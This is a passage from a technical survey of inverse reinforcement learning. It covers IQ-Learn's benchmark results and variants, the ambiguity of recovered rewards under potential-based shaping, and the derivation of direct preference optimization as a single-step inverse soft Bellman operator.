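On harder tasks, offline IQ-Learn does much worse. *Dual RL* (Sikchi, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 16 locomotion datasets, each with one expert demonstration and many transitions of mixed quality. It scored between 0.4 and 73, while the expert scored between 89 and 131. It beat cloning the single demonstration on 11 of the 16 datasets. On four tasks with a simulated hand and datasets that included human demonstrations, it scored at most 14, while cloning the whole dataset scored between 81 and 123. The other methods had an advantage because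 IQ-Learn's objective has no natural way to use the additional transitions, but the scores also show that one demonstration provides little without access to the environment.

### With the environment, half expert and half learner

When the learner can act in the environment, Garg and colleagues estimate the value term on batches that are half demonstrations and half the learner's own transitions. This doesn't change the term's exact expectation, because the identity above holds for any policy's occupancy measure. But when there are only a few demonstrations, the learner's transitions include many states that the demonstrations don't, so the network can no longer fit the values of a few demonstrated states while fitting all the others poorly.

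The learner still cannot learn to recover from a mistake using the value term alone. In a state the expert never visited, the term depends on $V(s)$ and $V(s')$, but it does not connect an action's Q-value to the state the action leads to. The penalty makes that connection if it also covers the learner's transitions, just as RCAL's penalty covered non-expert data. In Garg and colleagues' derivation, the penalty applies only to expert data, but in their continuous-control experiments they also apply it to the learner's states, which they say makes learning more stable.

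The Loop MDP, adapted from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell, isolates this kind of recovery. An episode lasts 100 steps. From the starting state, the expert's action leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and the single demonstration goes to state 1. In state 2, one action earns a reward and leads back to state 1, but the demonstration never shows it. Averaged over five seeds, behavioral cloning scored 54, while SQIL and online IQ-Learn both scored 100. Behavioral cloning learned the wrong action in state 2 and so earned nothing there. The task can distinguish cloning from methods that use the dynamics, but it can't distinguish IQ-Learn from SQIL.

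### Results on robots and Atari

The main test of online IQ-Learn used five MuJoCo robots and one demonstration each, recorded from an agent that Garg and colleagues had trained with soft actor-critic. IQ-Learn used the chi-squared version. The scores are average returns:

| Robot | GAIL | Discriminator-Actor-Critic | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,305 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
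| HalfCheetah | 3,080 | 4,081 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 4,108 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 1,438 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 381 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

IQ-Learn reached at least 93% of the expert's score on every robot. Its lead over the other methods is largest on Humanoid, the most complex of the five robots, where none of them reached an eighth of the expert's score. Ten demonstrations raised the Humanoid scores of ValueDICE to 2,001 and GAIL to 372, and cloning scored 2,057. Ho and Ermon's GAIL had matched the expert on Humanoid with far more demonstrations, so its low score here doesn't mean it can't learn the task.

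On HalfCheetah with one demonstration, ValueDICE began to overfit after about 100,000 updates, while IQ-Learn reached the expert's score and stayed there.

For Atari, Garg and colleagues used 20 demonstrations from pre-trained agents. IQ-Learn came close to the expert on Space Invaders (807 to the expert's 823), Seaquest (2,349 to 2,393) and Pong (19 to 21), and scored somewhat higher on Qbert (12,940 to 11,496). It did less well on Breakout (320 to 376) and BeamRider (3,025 to 4,295). On Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, it converged after about 300,000 steps, while ordinary Q-learning with the true reward takes more than a million. GAIL and ValueDICE still scored about as well as random play after a million steps.

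IQ-Learn can also learn from demonstrations that contain only states. It replaces the expert's missing actions with actions sampled from its current policy. On Hopper, this scored 2,507 with one demonstration and 3,465 with ten. On Lunar Lander, it scored 20 with one demonstration, though results varied widely between runs, and 220 with ten.

### The penalty in the practical algorithm

Applying the penalty to the learner's transitions as well as the expert's changes the objective, and Garg and colleagues did not analyse the new one. Al-Hafez and colleagues did so in *LS-IQ*. With equal weights, the penalty is

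$$\psi(r) = \frac{c}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[r^2] + \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[r^2]\Big),$$

and the best reward for a given policy becomes

$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{\rho_E(s,a) - \rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a) + \rho_\pi(s,a)}.$$

This reward always lies between $-1/c$ and $1/c$, whereas the expert-only penalty sets no lower limit. Suppose the expert steers right 1% of the time and the learner half the time. With $c = 0.5$, the expert-only penalty gives a reward of −49 for right, and the mixed one gives −1.92. The new objective minimises the chi-squared divergence between the expert's occupancy measure and an equal mixture of the expert's and the learner's. This divergence never exceeds 1. (The main text of *LS-IQ* gives the limit as one half, but the proof in its appendix implies 1.) Al-Hafez and colleagues attribute the mixed penalty's greater stability to these limits.

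Completing the square, as in the derivation of SQIL, turns the same objective into

$$\min_Q \; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^2\big(\rho_E, \tfrac{1}{c}\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^2\big(\rho_\pi, -\tfrac{1}{c}\big) + \text{an entropy term},$$

where $\delta^2$ is the squared soft Bellman error. With $c = 1$, this amounts to soft Q-learning with a constant reward of 1 for the expert's transitions and −1 for the learner's. SQIL uses 1 and 0. The best reward above is also a linear function of SQIL's effective reward at its default setting, $\rho_E/(\rho_E + \rho_\pi)$, so it too changes as the learner improves. The practical algorithm is therefore closer to SQIL than Garg and colleagues' criticism of SQIL suggests.

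With the mixed penalty, the closed-form policy $\pi_Q$ also no longer solves the inner problem. The penalty now depends on where the learner goes, which changes the learner's reward in that problem from $r$ to $r + \tfrac{c}{2}r^2$. Al-Hafez and colleagues correct for this with an additional network that estimates the discounted sum of squared rewards, but the correction had little effect in their experiments. One reason may be that $r + \tfrac{c}{2}r^2$ increases with $r$ for $r$ between $-1/c$ and $1/c$, so it ranks single steps in the same order as $r$.

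Two other changes mattered more. Because the target rewards are constant, Q-values without entropy should stay within $\pm\frac{1}{c(1-\gamma)}$, so LS-IQ clips its targets to this range. LS-IQ also replaces the learned target for every expert transition with the upper limit. Al-Hafez and colleagues say that only intuition justifies this fixed target, but it improved performance considerably. Because every demonstrated action now has the same target Q-value, the demonstrations no longer provide information about which expert actions matter more.

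In an ablation on Humanoid, the researchers removed parts of LS-IQ, and none of the runs used the fixed targets. They set $c = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, which puts the Q-value limits at ±200. With clipping and their treatment of episode endings, the agent learned the task. Without the treatment of endings, some runs failed. In those runs, ordinary transitions had Q-values as low as those of transitions that ended the episode, so the agent had no incentive to stay upright. When the researchers also removed clipping, some runs still did reasonably well, but the Q-values exploded and results varied widely.

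For their main comparison, Al-Hafez and colleagues reimplemented two variants of IQ-Learn in a common framework. One uses the telescoped value term, and the other averages the implicit reward directly over the learner's transitions. The direct variant did poorly on Hopper, Walker and a simulated Atlas robot, all of which can fall and end the episode early. Al-Hafez and colleagues argue that it penalises falling too little, and that the telescoped variant suffers less because it treats every state the learner visits as a starting state. LS-IQ matched or outperformed both variants, as well as GAIL and SQIL, with 1 to 25 demonstrations. When learning from states alone, the direct variant failed to converge on any of the robots, while LS-IQ, which trained a network to predict the missing actions from consecutive states, lost little performance.

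### The same objective without a reward

Sikchi and colleagues reach IQ-Learn from another direction, without inferring a reward at all. They begin with a standard reinforcement-learning problem in which the learner maximises a known reward while staying close to some recorded data:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[r] - D_f(\rho_\pi \,\|\, \rho_O),$$

where $\rho_O$ is the occupancy measure of the data and $D_f$ is an f-divergence, a family that includes the KL and chi-squared divergences. One can search over occupancy measures directly, provided that they satisfy a flow constraint: the visits to each state must equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from other states. Each state-action pair has one such constraint, and its Lagrange multiplier is $Q(s,a)$. Eliminating the occupancy measure gives what Sikchi and colleagues call the dual-Q form:

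$$\max_\pi \min_Q \; (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0,\,a_0\sim\pi}[Q(s_0,a_0)] + \mathbb{E}_{\rho_O}\Big[f^*\big(r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s',a')] - Q(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

Here $f^*$ is the convex conjugate of the function that defines the divergence. If the reward is zero everywhere and the data are the expert's demonstrations, the expression inside $f^*$ is the negative of the implicit reward. Replacing the ordinary Bellman operator with the soft one and reversing the sign of the whole objective then gives IQ-Learn's objective, with $\phi(x) = -f^*(-x)$.

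This derivation doesn't assume that the expert was maximising anything. The Q-function enforces consistency between visits to successive states, and computing a reward from it is optional. The dual-Q form also includes conservative Q-learning and implicit behavioral cloning, which trains a score for each action by contrasting the expert's actions with others.

IQ-Learn cannot easily use low-quality recordings because the expectation in its dual form covers only the expert's data. Sikchi and colleagues' method, ReCOIL, mixes the low-quality data into both the expert's and the learner's distributions and matches the two mixtures, which agree only when the learner matches the expert. On the 16 locomotion datasets, ReCOIL scored between 50 and 127, compared with 0.4 to 73 for offline IQ-Learn.

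### Later use and remaining instability

Researchers have since applied the method beyond simulated robots. *RAPID* (2025) uses LS-IQ to train drones to navigate by camera, and *DO-IQS* (2025) adapts offline inverse Q-learning to optimal stopping, which means deciding when to end a process. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) uses IQ-Learn to extract a reward from expert placements. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) derives the same one-function objective for language models.

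The main complaint about IQ-Learn is still that its training is unstable. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) reports this problem from MuJoCo experiments that compare Garg and colleagues' published IQ-Learn code with a competing method. The cause may be that the network approximates the soft Q-function poorly. *RIZE* (2025) keeps the implicit reward but makes the penalty on it adaptive.

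*Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the reduction to a single function. Without the entropy bonus and the reward penalty, IQ-Learn's objective is the same as that paper's, but minimising over the policy first leaves a function of Q that can be highly non-smooth. For example, the soft value becomes an ordinary maximum, whose slope jumps whenever the best action changes. IQ-Learn therefore relies heavily on the entropy bonus and the penalty to make the objective smooth enough to optimise. The paper's own algorithm, SPOIL, solves for Q first and improves the policy in small steps, which is more stable but requires the separate policy that IQ-Learn eliminated.

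## How far a recovered reward can be trusted

In the two-state example, action a leads from state 1 to state 2 and every other action ends the episode. Adding 1 to both Q-values in state 2 leaves the policy unchanged, because the policy depends only on differences within a state, but it changes the recovered reward. State 2 is now worth 2.386 instead of 1.386, so the reward for a falls from 0.752 to −0.148. The rewards for c and d each rise by 1, to 2.099 and 1. Recordings of the expert in this environment can't show which reward is right, however many there are.

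The choice of reward matters if the environment changes. Suppose action b now leads to state 2 and action a ends the episode. An agent planning with the original reward picks action a with probability 0.18, while one planning with the altered reward picks it with probability 0.04.

### Every reward that fits the same policy

Adding any function $\Phi(s)$ of the state to the Q-values changes the reward to

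$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\Phi(s')].$$

The soft value shifts by $\Phi(s)$ too, so the policy stays the same and the soft Bellman equation still holds. If the value is 0 once an episode ends, $\Phi$ must also be 0 there. Kang identifies this change as potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Shaping moves reward between the steps of a path. In the example, taking a and then c gives a discounted total of 1.741 under both rewards, but more of it comes at the second step under the altered reward.

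Two rewards that fit the same policy in the same environment can differ only by a shaping term. Kang credits this result to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and to Cao and colleagues. It follows because any reward is the sum of $\log\pi(a \mid s)$ and $V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$. Two rewards with the same optimal policy share the first term, so their difference is a shaping term in which $\Phi$ is the difference between their soft values.

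Choosing $\Phi = -V$ removes everything except $\log\pi(a \mid s)$. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that this log-policy is a valid reward and that every state has a soft value of zero under it. The value is zero because the action probabilities in each state sum to one, and the logarithm of one is zero. Behavioral cloning already produces this reward without inverse reinforcement learning. The reward can't be used to predict how the expert would adapt to new dynamics. Since every state has the same value, an agent trained on the log-policy has no reason to prefer one next state over another, and it repeats the expert's old action probabilities in any environment.

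IQ-Learn does not escape the ambiguity. Only its penalty selects one of the shaped rewards, and Kang calls this "a penalty preference rather than statistical identification". With a squared penalty of very small weight, the selected reward is the one with the smallest average square on the expert's data. The table gives this reward for the two-state example beside the others, with the probability of a after a and b have swapped destinations:

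| Reward | a | b | c | d | Probability of a before the swap | Probability of a after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.752 | 1 | 1.099 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 1 added to Q in state 2 | −0.148 | 1 | 2.099 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| Smallest average square | 0.107 | −0.291 | 0.382 | −0.717 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Log-policy | −0.313 | −1.313 | −0.288 | −1.386 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The smallest-square reward ranks a above b, the reverse of the original's ranking. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, IQ-Learn would return the smallest-square reward whichever of the four rewards the expert had.

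*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* proves how closely one can estimate a particular reward from a limited amount of data. Least squares selects that reward from the family of rewards consistent with the expert's behavior, so an estimate can converge to it without coming any closer to the expert's actual reward.

The discount factor adds further uncertainty. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the same Q-values would give a reward of 1.307 for a instead of 0.752, and the policy would fit just as well. Van der Laan and colleagues treat the discount factor as known, because inferring it from choices requires additional assumptions or information.

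### Questions that any of these rewards can answer

The difference in value between two policies is the same under every reward in the family, because shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount, as van der Laan and colleagues prove. For example, leaving out entropy, a policy that always picks b earns 1 under the original reward and −1.313 under the log-policy, while one that always picks a and then c earns 1.741 and −0.572. The second policy earns 0.741 more under both rewards.

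The same reasoning covers a change in the available actions. If someone removed action d from state 2, all four rewards in the table would predict that the agent picks a 68% of the time instead of 73%. A company could therefore use any of them to predict how its customers would respond if it withdrew a product, provided that the customers fit the model. These results hold only if the transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same.

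### Pinning down the reward

Predicting behaviour under new dynamics requires an additional assumption or more data. Econometricians usually assume they know the reward of one action, called the anchor action, in each state. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor action is replacing the engine, and the researcher supplies its cost instead of estimating it.

If $a_s$ is the anchor in state $s$, the soft Bellman equation for that action becomes

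$$V(s) = r(s,a_s) - \log\pi(a_s \mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \mid s,a_s}[V(s')].$$

Every term except $V$ is known or can be estimated, and the equation has exactly one solution because the discount factor shrinks any error. Suppose we know that the reward is 1 for b and 0 for d. The expert picks d a quarter of the time, so the value of state 2 is $0 - \log 0.25 = 1.386$. The expert picks b with probability 0.269, so the value of state 1 is $1 - \log 0.269 = 2.313$. Substituting these values into the reward formula gives 0.752 for a and 1.099 for c, which match the original rewards.

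An incorrect anchor fits the recordings as well as a correct one. For example, assuming that d earns 1 would produce the altered reward. Setting the anchor's reward to 0 in every state is convenient, but it is safe only if that action is neutral in every state. Even a correct anchor can cause errors if the expert rarely takes it. If the expert takes it once in a thousand visits to a state, the estimate of $\log\pi(a_s \mid s)$ depends on very few examples, and its error affects the reward of every action in that state.

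Kang also describes GLADIUS, a training method that uses anchors with neural networks. It fits a Q-function to the expert's choices by maximum likelihood and adds a squared Bellman error only where the expert took the anchor action. Another network learns to predict $V(s')$ from the current state and action. GLADIUS uses this network's error to subtract the variance added by squaring a residual that uses only one sampled next state. The reward is Q minus the discounted prediction, so the method does not need a model of the transition probabilities. Unlike IQ-Learn, which pulls the reward towards zero on all of the expert's data, GLADIUS fixes the reward only where someone has supplied its value.

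Van der Laan and colleagues generalise the anchor by assuming that the average reward in each state under some reference policy is known. Only one reward in the family matches those averages. The previous method is the special case in which the reference policy always takes the anchor action. The averages can also be measured, for example from a smaller dataset that records rewards as well as actions. Measured averages are better evidence than a convention, but they require collecting that extra data.

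Another remedy is to watch the same expert in more than one environment. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* describes the ambiguity as a limit on what a single environment can reveal. Suppose an expert with the original reward has adapted to the swap and now picks a 18% of the time. The log-odds of a over b equal the difference in their Q-values:

$$r(1,a) - r(1,b) + 0.9\,V(2) = 1 \quad\text{before the swap},$$

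$$r(1,a) - r(1,b) - 0.9\,V(2) = -1.495 \quad\text{after it}.$$

Adding the equations shows that a earns 0.248 less than b, and subtracting them shows that state 2 is worth 1.386. The rewards for c and d follow. The rewards for a and b could still rise or fall by the same amount, because no action leads back to state 1. The method needs an expert whose reward has stayed the same and who has learned the new dynamics. An expert still acting out of habit would make the recovered reward look like the log-policy.

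### Rewards that depend only on the state

AIRL's remedy is to let the reward depend only on the state. Kang's proof shows why this works and when it fails. If two state-only rewards explain the same policy, their difference is

$$r_1(s) - r_2(s) = \Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \mid s,a}[\Phi(s')].$$

The left side does not depend on the action, so the average of $\Phi$ over next states must be the same for every action. In a deterministic environment, all states reachable in one step from $s$ must therefore have the same $\Phi$. If every state has a predecessor, and any two states are connected by a chain in which each consecutive pair shares a predecessor, then $\Phi$ is constant and the two rewards differ only by a constant.

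A corridor with one way forward has no such links, so the proof fails there. It can also fail when transitions are random. One action might always lead to a state where $\Phi$ is 1, and another might lead to states where it is 0 or 2 with equal probability. The average of $\Phi$ is then 1 for both actions, although $\Phi$ is not constant. AIRL must also have converged exactly, because otherwise its discriminator still reflects the gap between the learner and the expert.

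An unknown constant in the recovered reward is harmless in a task that never ends. But if episodes can end early, adding the same amount to every step makes the agent more or less likely to end them.

The data can contradict a state-only reward but never an anchor. In state 2, c and d both end the episode, so under a state-only reward the agent would pick each half the time. The expert picks c 75% of the time, so the reward must depend on the action. Garg and colleagues offer a version of IQ-Learn that predicts state-only rewards, but the same conditions apply to it. They plot the result for a point-maze task.

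### Correlations with the true reward

Garg and colleagues compared IQ-Learn's implicit rewards with the rewards built into their test environments. They report correlations of 0.99 on CartPole and Hopper, 0.92 on Lunar Lander, 0.86 on HalfCheetah and 0.67 on Pong. On Hopper, the correlation was 0.90 for GAIL and 0.72 for SQIL. They conclude that IQ-Learn can be used for inverse reinforcement learning.

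The Hopper figures compare total rewards over whole episodes. The CartPole figure almost certainly does too, because the true reward there is 1 at every step and correlation with a constant is undefined. An episode's total true reward on CartPole is its length, so a learned reward equal to any positive constant would give a correlation of 1.

Hopper has a milder form of this problem because the robot earns a bonus for every step it stays upright and the episode ends when it falls. Any learned reward that is usually positive gives longer episodes higher totals. This may be why GAIL scored 0.90 even though its discriminator should in theory stop distinguishing actions once the learner matches the expert.

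Comparing episode totals also fails to reveal shaping. In the two-state example, the three possible episodes have the same discounted totals under the original and altered rewards, so the correlation between totals is 1. The correlation between individual rewards is only 0.28 when the four state-action pairs are weighted equally. Using the log-policy as the reward lowers every discounted total by 2.313, so its totals also have a correlation of 1 with the original totals.

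A perfectly cloned policy would therefore pass the test in a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, if the expert was optimal for the true reward plus the entropy bonus. Summing rewards without discounting, or starting from different states, would weaken the cancellation, but not necessarily by much. In the example, the undiscounted totals still have a correlation above 0.99. The Hopper result is therefore good evidence that IQ-Learn's reward ranks whole episodes correctly in the original environment, but weak evidence that the method has separated immediate reward from the value of what follows.

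Correlations at single steps are lower. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared nine methods in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, using three mazes, a simulated kitchen and two manipulation tasks. They scored every method on the same state-action samples. IQ-Learn's correlation with the true reward averaged 0.53, the second lowest of the nine, and ranged from 0.34 in the kitchen to 0.65 in the largest maze. AIRL averaged 0.66 and ValueDICE 0.64.

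The tasks differ from those in the IQ-Learn paper, so the gap between 0.53 and 0.99 is not due only to the change of measure. A low single-step score is also hard to interpret, because shaping can lower it without making the reward worse in the original environment. But an agent facing new dynamics needs the rewards at individual steps to be right, and matching the total reward does not guarantee that.

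Garg and colleagues also found that IQ-Learn's rewards on a small grid world closely resembled those from classical maximum-entropy IRL, which suggests that the two methods solve much the same problem. But both methods are subject to the same ambiguity, so we cannot conclude from their agreement that either recovered the true reward.

### Retraining and changed dynamics

A more practical test is to train a new policy on the recovered reward and see how well it performs. In the original environment, this can reveal failed optimisation, but it can't distinguish between the rewards in the table because training on any of them would produce the expert's policy.

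Telling the four rewards apart requires freezing the reward, changing the dynamics and retraining the policy. Fu and colleagues did this with AIRL, and the state-only reward worked better than the unrestricted one. Shaping explains the difference, because an unrestricted reward can absorb the value of the next state, and that value is out of date once the same action leads to a different state.

Garg and colleagues do not claim that IQ-Learn's rewards transfer in this way. They list as a limitation that the "recovered rewards depend on the environment dynamics", which prevents straightforward use in new environments. Their robustness experiments changed something other than the dynamics. In one, using Lunar Lander, the lander started near the top-left corner of the screen, while the ten demonstrations came from the usual start. With access to the environment, IQ-Learn learned to fly back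 to the centre and land, scoring 250 on average. Without access, the lander usually flew off the screen.

In the other experiment, a two-jointed arm had to reach a target whose position changed every episode. The expert scored about 990. Online IQ-Learn scored 271 with one demonstration, 735 with 20 and 926 with 50. With 50 demonstrations, behavioral cloning scored 325 and GAIL scored 440. Offline IQ-Learn scored only 325 with 20 demonstrations. Garg and colleagues say that a reward learned offline from one demonstration overfits to a particular target.

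In both experiments, the physics stayed the same and IQ-Learn fitted its Q-function while training on the new starts or targets. The results show that IQ-Learn can generalise, but they don't show whether a finished reward is useful to another agent.

### Fitting a reward network to the Q-function

Garg and colleagues suggest training an explicit reward model from the finished soft Q-function. Chen and colleagues do this in loop-free inverse reinforcement learning (LFIRL), which works from recorded data alone and trains each part once, without alternating between a reward and a policy.

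1. Train a diffusion policy on the demonstrations. Such a policy generates an action by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting it, so it has to learn which small changes to an action make it more likely. These changes follow the gradient of $\log\pi(a \mid s)$ with respect to the action.
2. Train a Q-network to have the same gradient, up to the temperature. Since $\log\pi = Q - V$ and $V$ does not depend on the action, the gradients of $\log\pi$ and $Q$ are equal at a temperature of 1. An additional loss keeps the expert's action ahead of slightly altered ones. Another network then learns the soft value.
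3. Train a network $b(s)$ to supply the state-dependent offset, which the gradient cannot reveal, and fit the soft value again with the offset included.
4. Train a reward network to predict $Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$.

Unlike computing the reward directly from Q, the last step makes it possible to score an action without a simulator or a sampled next state. The network does not take the next state as input, so apart from the clipping of extreme values, it learns the average over possible next states. The drawback is that LFIRL brings back the separate reward model.

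Chen and colleagues choose the offset by making the squared implicit rewards small, as IQ-Learn does, and by requiring Q to be 0 in absorbing states, such as the end of a game, which the agent never leaves and which give no reward. This requirement fixes the offset in those states, where the true value is known, but not elsewhere. Under all four rewards in the table, the end of an episode has value 0, so they all meet the requirement, and the choice between them depends on the preference for small rewards.

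The rewards LFIRL recovered had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true reward, the highest of the nine methods. On the smallest maze, LFIRL took 0.43 hours to train, including the diffusion policy, compared with 6.88 for IQ-Learn and 1.38 for AIRL, the next fastest. For the mazes and the kitchen, Chen and colleagues also trained new policies on the recovered rewards with soft actor-critic, and LFIRL was best or close to best in most of these tests. They call its rewards "transferable", but they tested the new policies in the original environment, where shaping does not change the best policy.

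Removing the offset network consistently lowered performance across the tasks. In theory, changing the offset should merely reshape the reward, provided $\Phi$ is 0 at the end of an episode. Without the offset network, nothing holds Q to 0 there, so a new learner that treats an ended episode as worth 0 would gain or lose by finishing early. Large, irregular offsets would also make the reward harder to fit, particularly because Chen and colleagues clip extreme values before training the reward network.

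## Direct preference optimization and the reward as a ratio of two policies

A state-dependent offset in a reward doesn't matter if rewards are compared only within the same state. Preference data for language models fits this case because people compare two responses to the same prompt. DPO uses this to remove from its reward formula a term that would be impossible to compute.

### Deriving the loss

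The derivation starts from the last step of RLHF. For a prompt $x$, developers look for the policy that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big].$$

Rafailov and colleagues take the solution from earlier work:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

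The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Substituting this back into the objective gives $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy and the KL divergence is never negative, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

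Computing $Z(x)$ would take a sum over every possible response. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can write about $10^{470}$ different responses of 100 tokens. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\Big).$$

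DPO replaces $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained, $\pi$, and minimises the average of $-\log P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$ over the recorded pairs. Like ASAF's loss, this is a logistic loss on policy log-ratios. Each training step needs only the log-probabilities of two recorded responses under two models, so the policy doesn't have to generate new responses.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) points out that proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for the reinforcement-learning step of RLHF, also needs a critic network to estimate values. RLHF with PPO therefore uses four models: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the critic. DPO needs only the policy and the reference policy.

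### A worked example

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and training raises the preferred response's probability from 0.02 to 0.04 and lowers the rejected response's from 0.05 to 0.025. The implicit rewards are $0.1 \times \log 2 \approx 0.069$ and $0.1 \times \log 0.5 \approx -0.069$. The gap is about 0.139, so the model predicts that people choose the preferred response with probability $\sigma(0.139)$, or about 0.53. Before training, the policy and the reference policy were identical, so both implicit rewards were 0 and the predicted probability was 0.5.

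With such a small $\beta$, doubling one probability and halving the other hardly changes the prediction. Predicting that 73% of people choose the first response takes a reward gap of 1, so the odds between the two responses must change by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. In a long response, small changes to each token can produce a factor of this size. If each token in a 100-token response becomes 10% more likely, the probability of the whole response rises by a factor of nearly 14,000.

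The loss depends only on the gap, so training can lower the probability of both responses. If the preferred response had fallen from 0.02 to 0.01 and the other from 0.05 to 0.00625, the loss would have been the same as before. The lost probability would have gone to responses that nobody had compared. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) cites an empirical study by Tajwar and colleagues that observed this side effect.

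### What DPO does without

The DPO loss is the Bradley-Terry loss used to train reward models, with the scaled log-ratio in place of the reward network's output. DPO therefore still fits a reward to human preferences, which is why Rafailov and colleagues claim only to avoid a standalone reward model. Scoring a response with the implicit reward requires running it through both models and subtracting the log-probabilities.

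Other methods from about the same time also trained on preferences without reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues describe SLiC-HF, which pushes the log-probability of the preferred response above the other's by a fixed margin, much as the large-margin classifier behind RCAL did with expert actions. The developer picks the margin, whereas DPO's loss follows from a model of how people choose and from the KL-penalised objective. Another method, RRHF, still uses a separate reward model to rank the responses it trains on.

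### The soft Bellman equation for a single step

DPO's reward formula is a special case of the inverse soft Bellman operator. To see this, replace the entropy bonus with the KL penalty. The soft value and the optimal policy become

$$V(s) = \beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\exp\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\exp\Big(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\beta}\Big).$$

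Solving the second equation for Q and subtracting the discounted value of the next state gives

$$r(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

DPO's derivation treats the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action. The episode ends after that action, so the next state has value 0, Q equals the reward, and $V(x) = \beta\log Z(x)$. This gives DPO's formula. Rafailov and colleagues also interpret their normaliser as a soft value.

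Leaving out $V(x)$ is much safer here than in a task with many steps. In the earlier two-state example, an offset in state 2 changed the reward for the action leading there, which mattered once the dynamics changed. With a single step, no action leads to another state, so leaving out $V(x)$ only lowers the reward of every response to a prompt by the same amount. Treating each token as an action brings the next-state term back. Even with a single step, implicit rewards for different prompts are still not comparable, so a score of 0.5 on one prompt and 0.2 on another doesn't mean that people would rate the first response higher.

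Preferences also provide information that demonstrations lack. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, enough comparisons determine every difference in reward between responses to the same prompt. An expert's choices also reflect the value of what comes later, so many rewards are consistent with the demonstrations, and IQ-Learn uses a penalty to select one.

But DPO's reward formula, like the inverse soft Bellman operator, gives a reward for any policy, even one trained without human preferences. So retraining on its implicit reward, with the same $\beta$ and reference policy, can't test whether that reward reflects what people want.

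### Theorem 1 and its limits

DPO can represent any human preferences that a reward function can, even though its implicit reward is always a log-ratio of two policies. Rafailov and colleagues prove this in Theorem 1, assuming that the reference policy gives every response some probability and that $\beta$ is above 0.

Two rewards are equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. By Theorem 1, every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$ from any reward in the class puts it in this form.

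Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, the reference policy picks each half the time, and $\beta = 1$. Rewards of 1 and 0 give $\log Z = 0.62$, and rewards of 5 and 4 give $\log Z = 4.62$. Subtracting $\log Z$ from the rewards leaves 0.38 and −0.62 in both cases, so the optimal policy picks the better response 73% of the time.

Only one reward in each class has this form. If adding $f(x)$ to an implicit reward gave another implicit reward, the new policy would be the old one multiplied by $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$. Both policies' probabilities must sum to 1 over the responses, so $f(x)$ must be 0.

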